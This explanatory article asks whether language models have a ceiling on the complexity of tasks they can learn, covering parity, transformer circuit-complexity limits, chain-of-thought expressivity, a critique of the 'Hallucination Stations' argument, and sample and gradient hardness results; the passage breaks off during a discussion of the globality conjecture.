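# Is There a Ceiling on the Complexity of Tasks That Large Language Models Can Learn from Data?

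## What a ceiling on learning would mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets these weights by working through examples, so nobody writes out the rules the program follows. Nearly all large language models use the same neural network design, the transformer, in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions through a mechanism called attention.

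Large language models learn from examples, and some tasks might be too complex to learn that way. A ceiling would be a level of task complexity beyond which more data, size or computation of the same kind would not make a model succeed. Every model so far fails at something, but a failure is evidence of a ceiling only if a larger model with more training of the same sort would fail too.

### How developers make a model

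Developers start with random weights and a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. During pretraining, the model guesses the hidden next word in a fragment of text, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right word more probable. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) notes that the largest models train on almost all the data available on the internet. Besides facts, that text includes multiplication tables, worked solutions, program code and instructions, so a model can learn a procedure from a description of it as well as from examples of its results.

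Pretraining gives a model a great deal of knowledge, but the model uses little of it on request. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with a good response. The model still learns by predicting the next word, but from far less data, chosen more carefully. The demonstrations don't have to come from people. Those that show how to use tools typically come from a stronger model, according to *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026).

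The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem with a known answer several times, a program checks each final answer, and the training procedure makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers preferred this to rewards based on human preferences because a program could check the answer to every prompt in their collection. People supply the problems and the checker, but the model supplies the solutions it learns from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the method therefore cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. If all the attempts at a problem fail, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

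A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training, but the model can still write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that gives it more steps of computation before it answers. It can also call tools such as a calculator or a program interpreter. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the agent harness, the software around the model, as breaking a large project into tasks that the model can handle.

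All this makes "learned from data" an ambiguous phrase. A model that multiplies two long numbers by calling a calculator has learned when to call it and what to type, but the calculator does the multiplication. It is also hard to distinguish teaching a model a new ability from elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, time or light further training to get a model to show an ability it already has. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes everything after pretraining as additional data with which developers elicit particular behaviour. By that description, much of what looks like new learning makes what the model had already learned usable.

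### What makes a task complex

Researchers measure complexity in several ways. The simplest is input size, meaning how many digits, words or data points the model has to handle. Another is the number of dependent steps, which cannot start until an earlier step has finished. Others are the length of the shortest complete statement of the rule and the amount of computation the best known method needs. A rougher measure, popular because it applies to almost any task, is the time a skilled person takes. A speaker in CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at an MIT research centre, reported that by this measure the length of task models can manage was doubling about every seven months.

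A task often ranks high on one of these measures and low on another. Reciting the capital of every country takes no chain of reasoning, but no rule for it is much shorter than the list. The problem of finding the shortest route through thirty towns can be stated with a one-line instruction and a one-page map, but trying every route would take impractically long.

In trained networks too, a task with smaller inputs can be harder to learn. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on tasks of adjustable size. The networks learned to fetch the item at a given position in a list at every length tested, up to 256. They failed to learn to chain three lookups, each depending on the one before, even on inputs of length 8.

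The time a task takes humans can mislead in the other direction. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, points out that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, could write code for complex fluid simulations, which would take a specialist a long time. When told to give only the answer, the same model said that 11000 has an odd number of 1s, though it has two.

François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, argues in *Deep Learning with Python* (2025) that a model's success on a problem depends entirely on how familiar the problem is, not on how complex it is. If he is right, tests of increasing difficulty actually measure how models handle increasingly unfamiliar problems. To show a complexity ceiling, a study would have to hold familiarity constant while complexity rises, which few studies do.

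### Four kinds of limit

A model can fall short for quite different reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

A computation limit applies when no setting of the weights performs the task within the steps the model is allowed. An accountant who must name the total of a long receipt after a single glance faces a similar limit, and would gain much more from a pencil and five minutes than from more practice at addition.

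A training limit means that suitable weights exist, but the training method does not find them from a feasible amount of data. It is like guessing the combination of a lock, where a near miss feels the same as a wild guess, so you can't use a failed attempt to work out which way to turn.

A data limit means that the examples or inputs do not contain enough information to determine the right answer. A doctor who knows only a patient's temperature, however skilled, cannot tell apart two illnesses that both begin with a fever. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) gives an experimental example, using models trained on "impossible" languages made by scrambling ordinary text. Larger models mastered various languages that had seemed unlearnable, which is evidence against inferring a ceiling from small models' results. The hardest languages to learn were those in which random shuffling left the meaning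 incomplete.

The last is a reliability limit, where the model can do each step but errors accumulate over many steps. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps without an error is about 37%.

Chollet distinguishes the first three in nearly the same way. He writes that for most tasks, either no network of reasonable size solves them, or one exists but may not be learnable, because the mapping is too complex or the right data are missing. He offers this to explain why networks fail, but it also shows that saying a network "fails" leaves the reason unspecified.

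### Parity, worked through

Parity is the task of saying whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The string 11000 contains two, so the answer is even. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) defines the task formally as computing x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ for random bits x₁ to xₙ, where ⊕ is addition with 1 + 1 = 0. Guessing without looking at the string is right half the time on average.

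With 20 bits there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. A table of the answers to all of them would take up 128 kilobytes, and a network that had stored it would score 100% without containing what we would normally call a rule. With 300 bits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a table is impossible. The same rule still works, though: start at even and switch at each 1.

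Memorising and learning a rule therefore produce the same results until the test uses examples outside the training set. A lookup table built from half of the 20-bit strings does no better than chance on the other half. Copying the answer from a similar stored string does not help either, because changing any single bit reverses the answer, which is also part of why it is hard to train a model on parity.

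A more demanding test is length generalisation, which means success on inputs longer than any seen in training. Altabaa and colleagues trained on sizes from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They reason that a large enough model can solve any one size by memorising a lookup table, but a model of fixed size that works at every size must have captured the structure of the task. Failure on long inputs is weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned the rule, because it can fail for reasons that have little to do with the rule. Quanta Magazine reports that Tom Goldstein and colleagues at the University of Maryland trained a transformer to add 20-digit numbers, and it was about 3% accurate on 100-digit numbers. When they attached extra information about position to each digit, accuracy rose to 98%.

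Real models often fall somewhere between memorizing a table and learning a rule. Sato examined multiplication errors in the Qwen2.5 family of models. A small model answered 42 for 1 × 21, which looks like a muddled memory of 2 × 21. A much larger one answered 1006 for 34 × 29 instead of 986. The last digit is correct and the error is exactly 20, as can happen when a person forgets a carry. Sato also found that the correlation between accuracy and frequency statistics from a large body of web text fell from about 0.27 in the smallest model to about 0.04 in the largest. This is decent evidence of a shift from recall towards a procedure that still produces some errors.

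Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, also makes it harder to tell what a model has learned, because the model can give a correct answer from memory without solving the problem. Changing the question can expose this. Chollet recalls that for some months after ChatGPT's release, it answered that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, because the web is full of the version with one kilo of each. Parity avoids contamination almost entirely, because a new random string of 300 bits is extremely unlikely to have appeared before.

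Now suppose that a model scores 50% on such strings. It would be tempting to conclude that parity is beyond it, but each of the four limits can produce that very score:

- The model may have to answer in one pass, and one pass may not be enough. Whether it is depends on technical assumptions, including how precisely the network stores its numbers.
- Training may never have found the rule. In the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers could not fit even the parity examples they trained on, and the three put this down to learning. Several theories had correctly predicted the failure, for what they consider the wrong reason.
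- The input may have lost a bit on the way. With 299 of the 300 bits, the best possible score is exactly 50%.
- The model may know the rule and apply it step by step, with a 1% chance of a slip at each bit. Slips can cancel out, so the chance of a correct final answer is (1 + 0.98³⁰⁰)/2, or about 50.1%.

Another possibility is that the model has the ability but nobody elicited it. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that a transformer can, in principle, work through parity in small written steps. Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off, and the models struggled with most tasks as inputs grew. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the task settings up to size 128, including parity. With a tool that runs code, the problem disappears, since a one-line program can count the 1s in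 a string of any length.

### Two readings of the same record

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, holds that networks generalise within the range of their training data and tend to break down outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), he traces this argument to his 1998 work and finds it confirmed by an Apple study in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of simple puzzles. Chollet similarly argues that models store many small programs during training and reapply or blend them, but cannot put together a new one when a problem requires it. Both hold that scale adds to the stock of patterns without fixing the underlying weakness, though neither claims that models are useless.

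Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, draws the opposite conclusion from this history. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei said that clever new methods matter little compared with computation, the amount and breadth of data, length of training and an objective that can keep scaling. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of literary text and generalised poorly, he said, and models began to generalise when GPT-2 trained on a broad range of internet text. He expects reinforcement learning to repeat the pattern as it spreads from mathematics contests to many other tasks. Patel has since moved towards this view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, after watching its progress in domains with checkable answers. He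 still grants, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that current models lack basic learning capabilities, which makes them less productive.

Both sides have supporting results. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the "accuracy collapse" that the Apple team reported with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and an open research problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026.

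Part of the disagreement is about efficiency. The essay *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* imagines a world excited about machines that sort lists by a slow but fully general method. A sceptic there keeps naming a list length that the machines will never sort and is repeatedly proved wrong, though right that the method wastes resources. The essay argues that when a language model memorises, the capacity it needs grows with the variety and complexity of tasks, while a general procedure needs only a fixed amount. A sceptic who names a particular task as impossible is therefore likely to be wrong. The better sceptical claim is that the resources needed for the next task will grow faster than anyone can supply them. Consistent with this, Binghui Peng, who has proved limits on transformers, told Quanta in 2025 that a larger model can solve much harder problems,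 but that if the problems grow as well, they become hard again for the larger model.

The two sides also disagree about what produced the gains credited to scaling. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), Marcus now argues that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming while telling the public a simpler story about size. Infobae cites an estimate that 98.4% of the code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. If such a system gets a 300-bit parity right by running a short script, Marcus can count it as a success for hybrid systems. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the network itself could have learned parity from examples.

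## Proofs about what a transformer can compute

Neither more data nor a better training method can overcome a limit on what a model can compute. Computer scientists have tried to prove that such limits put some tasks out of reach, and they have partly succeeded for models that must answer at once. For models that can write out their working, the proofs mostly indicate that such tasks are within reach.

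### One pass is a fixed number of steps

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. These lists go through a stack of layers, each of which processes all the tokens at the same time. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of numbers from other tokens, and the layer then does a small separate calculation for each token. After the last layer, the model outputs one token.

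Developers choose the number of layers before training, and it is the same for a prompt of ten tokens as for one of 100,000. A longer prompt takes more computation, but the extra work happens in parallel, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

Complexity theorists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, and whose gates can test whether most of their inputs are 1. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith showed in 2022 that such circuits can reproduce one pass of a transformer with a simplified form of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal later extended this to the softmax attention of real models,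 according to Altabaa and colleagues. Softmax attention computes a weighted average, which consists of sums and a division, and these circuits can do both in fixed depth. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be turned into a circuit of fixed depth, so any problem it can solve in one pass is in TC0.

Majority voting is the simplest example of a problem in TC0, since one gate can tell whether more than half the inputs are 1. Parity, the problem of telling whether the number of 1s is odd, is also in TC0. For four bits, one gate can test for at least one 1, another for at least two, and so on up to four. The number of 1s is odd if there is at least one but not two, or at least three but not four. For 300 bits, the same design needs 300 counting gates and no extra depth.

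Without majority gates, TC0 shrinks to AC0, whose circuits use only AND, OR and NOT gates. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) notes that majority lies outside AC0, so TC0 is strictly larger. Parity also lies outside AC0. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) cites a 1986 theorem by Johan Håstad that a depth-h circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs 2^Ω(N^(1/(h−1))) gates to compute the parity of N bits, so the number of gates grows exponentially for any fixed depth.

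Some theorists model attention as picking out a single position instead of averaging over many. A transformer like that falls inside AC0, so it provably cannot compute parity at every length. Whether "transformers can't do parity" is a theorem therefore depends on which idealisation of attention one uses. A problem's membership in TC0 also doesn't guarantee that a transformer can solve it, since Altabaa and colleagues point out that transformers with fixed numerical precision cannot solve every problem in the class.

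### The conjecture behind the best-known limits

Theorists look just above TC0 for problems that one pass can't solve. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (2026) defines NC1 as the problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits in which each gate takes a bounded number of inputs and depth grows logarithmically with input length, so doubling the input adds a constant amount of depth.

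The obvious way to evaluate a nested true/false formula, such as (TRUE AND FALSE) OR (NOT FALSE), is from the inside out. If a formula combines its values in pairs, eight values take three rounds and 1,024 take ten. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating such formulas is NC1-complete, which means that if TC0 circuits could do it, they could solve every other problem in NC1.

Working out where five cups end up after a long series of swaps is also NC1-complete. A person can do this with little memory by following the cups one swap at a time. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* points out that if TC0 and NC1 differ, they differ on some task of this sort, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve in one reading from left to right. The suspected weakness of a single transformer pass is therefore in following a sequence of changes, even when there is little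 to remember.

One pass provably stays within TC0, but the claim that it cannot evaluate formulas or track cups at every length depends on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Seeing vs. Counting* (November 2026) lists a chain of complexity classes that starts with TC0 and logarithmic space, and states that every step up is conjectured to be strict but none is proved. NC1 lies between those two classes, so a proof that it differs from TC0 would have settled the first step. The question was therefore still open in late 2026.

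If the conjecture is true, the theorem rules out success "at every length", so it guarantees that a model fails at some length, but not that anyone could ever write a prompt that long. If each layer of a hundred-layer model evaluated one level of a formula, for example, the model could handle a balanced formula with 2¹⁰⁰ values, which is far longer than any text.

### Counting the bits that attention can carry

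In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou asked how much information a layer can move. Suppose a prompt lists the employer of each of n people and the home city of each of n employers, and the model must name the home city of Anna's employer. This task is function composition, which means looking up a value in one table and using it to look up a value in another.

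In a single layer, the position that holds the question can fetch the name of Anna's employer, but it has to collect information from the table of cities at the same time, before it has that name. It therefore can't select the relevant entry, so in general the layer would have to carry the whole table, which takes about n log₂ n bits for n employers. A layer with H attention heads, each passing on d numbers and a normalising factor at p bits apiece, carries at most H(d + 1)p bits. When that is less than n log₂ n, the layer must get some questions wrong. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the capacity is 66,048 bits, enough for a table of about 5,300 employers.

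A second layer solves the problem because the employer's name is available by then, so the model can look up the right city. Real models have dozens of layers, so we can infer little about them from the one-layer bound alone. Lijie Chen, Peng and Hongxun Wu later proved a version for any fixed number of layers. If a transformer with L layers must chain L lookups, its width must grow as a power of the prompt length, but adding one layer can exponentially reduce the width needed.

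Their bound doesn't rely on any unproven conjecture. The proof counts the bits passed between positions and allows each position unlimited computation on the bits it receives, so the bound holds whether or not TC0 equals NC1. But it applies to each fixed network, so for any given chain of lookups, some transformer can compute it.

### Writing the steps down

All of these limits apply to a single pass. When a model writes a chain of thought, each new token joins the input and the model makes another pass. It can write down the value of the innermost bracket and use it to work out the next, or write down the order of the cups after each swap. The number of sequential steps therefore grows with the amount of text the model writes.

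A transformer that can write enough tokens can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that if the number of written tokens can grow only as a fixed power of the input length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including any that take cubic time.

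The earlier proofs relied on hard attention, which goes entirely to the highest-scoring positions. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved Turing completeness for softmax attention. Finding the place on a simulated tape is awkward with softmax, but averaging over positions is a natural way to count, so the proof simulates a counter machine, a type of computer that stores everything in a few whole numbers. The construction works for arbitrary inputs only when the network has information about the distances between tokens. Without it, the programs used in the proof can't even recognise palindromes.

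These are existence proofs, and they leave out most of what a developer would want to know, including how much computation a simulation takes and how to find the weights. A simulation that writes one token per step needs a trillion tokens for a trillion steps, and an input window long enough to hold whatever it must look back at. Jiang and colleagues do prove a learning guarantee, but for an idealised learner that sees every input up to some length, together with the steps it should write. There are over two billion strings of up to 30 bits, and the guarantee takes effect only beyond some unspecified length. It does not establish whether ordinary training finds such weights.

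### *Hallucination Stations*

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a much bolder claim. Varin Sikka of Stanford and Vishal Sikka of Vianai Systems argue that every language model has a ceiling on complexity, and that agents built on it inherit the ceiling. Their argument goes like this:

1. Attention over N tokens, each with d numbers, takes on the order of N²·d operations, whatever the tokens mean. On Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the Sikkas found that every prompt of 17 tokens took 109,243,372,873 operations.
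2. Nobody can correctly complete a task in fewer steps than it requires.
3. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, a sufficiently larger time allowance always makes some new problems solvable.
4. So if a prompt of length N contains a task that takes on the order of n³ steps or more, where n is less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate".
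5. An agent that checks another agent's work has the same budget, so in general it can't verify the answer either.

Step 2 and the theorem in step 3 are correct, but the theorem shows only that hard problems exist, not that any everyday task is one of them. Its proof is a diagonal argument, which constructs an artificial problem by running each faster program on its own code and reversing the answer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges similar caution about other impossibility results on hallucination that rest on diagonal arguments.

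The Sikkas also treat the computation one method needs as the computation the task needs. They say that a model cannot list every string of k tokens drawn from a set of n, because there are nᵏ of them. That is true of any computer when k is large. They then say that a model also cannot work out how many such strings there are, but the answer is nᵏ, which takes one short calculation.

Their example of a cubic task is multiplying two matrices. With two 100 × 100 matrices, each of the 10,000 entries in the answer is a sum of 100 products, so the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications. The prompt must contain both matrices, so it is at least about 20,000 tokens long. Llama-3.2-3B has d = 3,072, which makes the N²·d budget about 1.2 trillion, more than a million times what the task needs. The gap widens with larger matrices, because the prompt grows as n² and the budget therefore grows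 as n⁴, while the task grows as n³. More generally, if n is less than N, n³ can exceed N²·d only when the prompt is longer than d tokens.

Matrix multiplication doesn't require cubic time. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes OpenAI's November 2026 proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4. The total number of operations is also a poor guide to what a transformer can compute in one pass. A circuit can compute all the entries of a matrix product in parallel, so the task lies in TC0. Evaluating a nested formula takes far fewer operations, but probably more of them in sequence.

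The theorem has a larger problem, even for tasks that do exceed N²·d. The Sikkas describe each output token as the result of a calculation of that size, but they count only one such calculation for the whole response. A model that writes out the product of two 100 × 100 matrices makes at least one pass for each of the 10,000 entries. Each later pass takes less computation than the first because software reuses earlier results, but the total has no fixed limit and grows with a longer chain of thought.

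Sikka and Sikka anticipate this reply and give two reasons to doubt that reasoning models escape the ceiling. The first is that the basic operation is unchanged, and a single reasoning step may need more computation than that operation provides. This fails as a general argument because a model can split a step into smaller ones, as the simulations of Turing machines do. The second is that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks, which is a fair point about practice. At one token per multiplication, multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices would fill a window of a million tokens, and 200 × 200 matrices would need eight million. But this token limit depends on the size of the window and the price of tokens, so it isn't the ceiling that the theorem was meant to establish.

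With a tool that runs code, matrix multiplication becomes as trivial as parity. An opinion piece in the Financial Express argues that tools only move the problem, because the model must still decide when to delegate, and a model that can't recognise its own ceiling may not use the tool. That can happen, but it is a claim about how models behave, and the time hierarchy theorem doesn't support it. Recognising that a prompt asks for a matrix product takes much less computation than calculating the product.

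The conclusion about checkers is the weakest part. The Sikkas say that verifying the answer to a cubic task would in general take at least cubic time. This has been known to be false for matrix multiplication since the 1970s, when Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test. His test checks whether C is the product of A and B by multiplying a random list x of 0s and 1s by B and then by A, and comparing the result with C times x. For 100 × 100 matrices, one trial takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of a million. Each trial catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so twenty trials miss it less than once in a million.

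Some answers are hard to check. The Sikkas use the travelling salesperson problem, where a checker has to confirm that a route through n cities is the shortest. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. They stipulate that the checker may use no shortcuts, but a standard method from 1962 finds the shortest route through 20 cities in a few hundred million steps. That method's running time still grows exponentially with n, so for large enough n a language model will fail, as will any other computer running the same method. The Sikkas grant that several models working together can do more than one model can, and they point to hybrid systems as a remedy.

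### What the refuted hypothesis takes away

Other results about transformers rest on assumptions about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all be satisfied at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. A strong version adds that, as the conditions get longer, the running time of the best possible method approaches that of trying every assignment of true and false to the variables.

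Both are false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) time for n variables (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*). The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute them. Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

For transformers, the results most affected are lower bounds that ruled out faster alternatives to attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the prompt quadruples that part of the work, and researchers have long looked for something faster. Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues, whom the Sikkas cite on attention's running time, proved in 2023 that self-attention takes quadratic time unless the strong hypothesis is false. Since the hypothesis turned out to be false, the theorem no longer rules out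 a faster method, but that doesn't automatically provide one. Chukhin explains that for related problems the reductions go only one way, so a fast algorithm for satisfiability doesn't automatically give fast algorithms for the rest.

Much of this work can probably be repaired. Proofs of this kind often use the orthogonal vectors problem, which gives two lists of n strings of 0s and 1s and asks for a string from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same place. The conjecture that no algorithm can do much better than trying all n² pairs remains open, according to Chukhin, so a proof that relies on it can assume it directly. The older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues propose as a replacement, preserves many exponential lower bounds with slightly smaller exponents, but it is less useful here because it is compatible with an algorithm that reduces n² to n^1.9.

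The refutation does not affect the TC0 results, since Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a transformer by a circuit makes no assumption about 3-SAT. The communication bounds don't rely on such an assumption either. The refutation is also not direct evidence against the separate conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1.

Still, it should make people a bit more careful about relying on what is "widely believed". Chukhin notes that a well-known conjecture about 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero, was refuted in the same month. Ryan Williams of MIT, a long-standing public sceptic of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Other standard beliefs have done better. Aaronson describes proofs by OpenAI and Anthropic that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. If TC0 and NC1 were equal, fixed-depth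 circuits could evaluate nested formulas, and the best-known argument that a transformer can't do so in one pass would fail, though Chen, Peng and Wu's bound on chained lookups would still hold.

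## Proofs about what training can find

Suitable weights exist for a vast range of tasks if a transformer can write out its steps, but training still has to find them. The examples must contain enough information to identify the right rule, and the training procedure must be able to use that information. The number of examples is the smaller problem, and most of the hardness proofs concern the search for the weights.

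### How many examples are enough

If a model can fit every possible yes-or-no labelling of a set of inputs by adjusting its weights, its success on half of them is no evidence that it will be right on the other half. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that a model can fit in this way. A model that can only pick a cut-off on a line and answer yes above it has a VC dimension of 1, since it can never answer yes to the lower of two points and no to the higher. When a model has many more training examples than its VC dimension, a perfect fit is unlikely to be luck, so any weights that fit the examples will probably work on new inputs from the same source.

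Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, bound the VC dimension of transformers with L layers, W weights and inputs of T tokens. It is at most of order L·W·log(TW), and some transformers nearly match this, with a VC dimension of order L·W·log(TW/L). For 30 layers, a billion weights and 1,000 tokens, the formula gives roughly a trillion examples in the worst case, ignoring constant factors. Making the inputs a thousand times longer raises that number by only a quarter, so for a network of a given size, longer inputs alone don't make the data requirement impossible to meet.

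The three also considered examples that show every step of a chain of thought. If the chain has T′ tokens, a learner that matches every token needs about L·W·log((T + T′)W)/ε examples to get the share of wrong answers below ε, and no other way of using the steps does much better. Nobody yet knows how many examples a learner needs if it gets only the question and the final answer. The bounds apply to hard attention. For softmax attention, which real models use, the best known bound grows as a power of T.

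These bounds also leave out the computation needed to find the weights, which can be enormous. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, prove a smaller bound on the number of examples for tasks that a program in C-RASP can solve. C-RASP is a small programming language that counts symbols and compares the counts, and its programs translate into transformers. For a network with L layers of width d, the bound grows as L·d, although the network has on the order of L·d² weights. But their learner draws complete sets of weights at random until one fits every example, and if even a few hundred weights have to be right, it would not finish in any practical amount of time.

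### Enough data and no signal

Real training uses gradients, which are much faster than guessing when they point toward a solution. They don't when the task is to learn parity over a hidden subset of bits. Suppose someone secretly chooses some of 100 positions. Each example is a random string of 100 bits, labeled with the parity of the bits at the chosen positions, meaning whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets.

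Very few examples are enough to identify the right subset. Each position gets an unknown that equals 1 if the position is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. Each example is then a linear equation in 100 unknowns, with 1 + 1 = 0, and 100 independent equations determine all the unknowns. A batch of 110 random examples contains 100 independent ones about 99.9% of the time, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about a million steps.

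Gradient training computes which small change to the weights would reduce the average error over the examples, rather than solving equations. It relies on a partly right guess scoring better than a wrong one, which doesn't happen in this problem. Any two different subsets give answers that agree on exactly half of all strings, even if the subsets differ in a single position, because flipping the bit at a position that is in only one of them changes one answer and not the other. The answers from every wrong subset therefore have zero correlation with the right answers.

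The same is nearly true of anything else the network might compute along the way. The gradient depends on the secret subset only through the correlation between the labels and some function of the input, which is determined by the current weights. For any one such function, suitably scaled, the squared correlations with all 2¹⁰⁰ parities add up to at most 1, so the typical correlation is no more than 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Averaging over m examples leaves random noise of about 1/√m, so detecting a correlation that small would take around 10³⁰ examples.

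According to *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), gradient training needs on the order of nᵏ examples for an unknown subset of k out of n bits, so small subsets are easier. With 100 bits, that is about a million examples for a subset of three and 10²⁰ for a subset of ten.

The bound comes from Michael Kearns's statistical query model, in which the learner receives only averages with a small error. Real training uses batches of individual examples instead, and Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon have proved that gradient descent on a specially constructed network can imitate any efficient algorithm, including elimination. For ordinary fully connected networks, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a very similar bound as a conjecture, proved only under extra assumptions such as noise in the gradient. The bound is still a good explanation of why such training fails,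 since nobody expects an ordinary network to find elimination by chance.

### Sensitive rules need exact weights

If the rule uses all the bits, no subset is hidden and the argument from correlations no longer applies. Yet small transformers that trained only on final answers did no better than chance beyond length 8, according to *Ceiling of a Task*. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer an explanation. For a yes/no rule f and a string x, let s(x, f) be the number of bits that would change the answer if someone flipped them one at a time. The average sensitivity of f is the mean over all strings of length n:

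asₙ(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ s(x, f)

With three bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 3, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority has 1.5, because no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, while two of the three possible flips change it for each of the other six strings. A rule that reports only the first bit has 1. For n bits, average sensitivity is n for parity, about √n for majority, and still 1 for the first-bit rule.

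Attention has difficulty computing highly sensitive functions because it averages over positions, so a single bit in an input of length n changes the average by only about 1/n. To make the answer depend on every bit, the network has to magnify these tiny differences, which it can do through layer normalisation, an operation that rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread. The magnification has to grow with the length of the input, and slight changes to the weights disrupt it.

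Hahn and Rofin prove that for a transformer that answers +1 or −1, even a tiny random change to the weights alters the output on very long inputs. The expected squared change is at least about asₙ(f)/n, less a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width. For parity that ratio is 1, the same as the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. For majority it falls towards zero as n grows. Being close to the right weights therefore doesn't help with parity on long inputs, which also explains why a model can do well at its training length and fail on longer strings.

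The experiments fit the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers at lengths from 4 to 30 and measured how much small random changes to the weights damaged the answers. The damage rose steadily with length for parity, and was orders of magnitude smaller for majority and the first bit. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, it rose sharply just as the training error fell to zero. These runs also show that training can still learn parity at that length. The theorem covers only the limit of very long inputs, and only encoders, in which each token can attend to later ones, unlike in most language models. It describes the loss landscape but doesn't prove that training can't find a solution.

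### The globality conjecture

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure meant to cover any task, called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs in the input, give noticeable information about the answer. Information is noticeable if it shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n, where n is the input length. For the parity of k hidden bits, where k is at most half of n, the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 of those bits give no noticeable information about the parity.

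In the main example, the model must decide whether two marked points in a network of links are connected. The links form either one ring of 2n points or two separate rings of n points each, with one marked point in each ring. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n reached 7.

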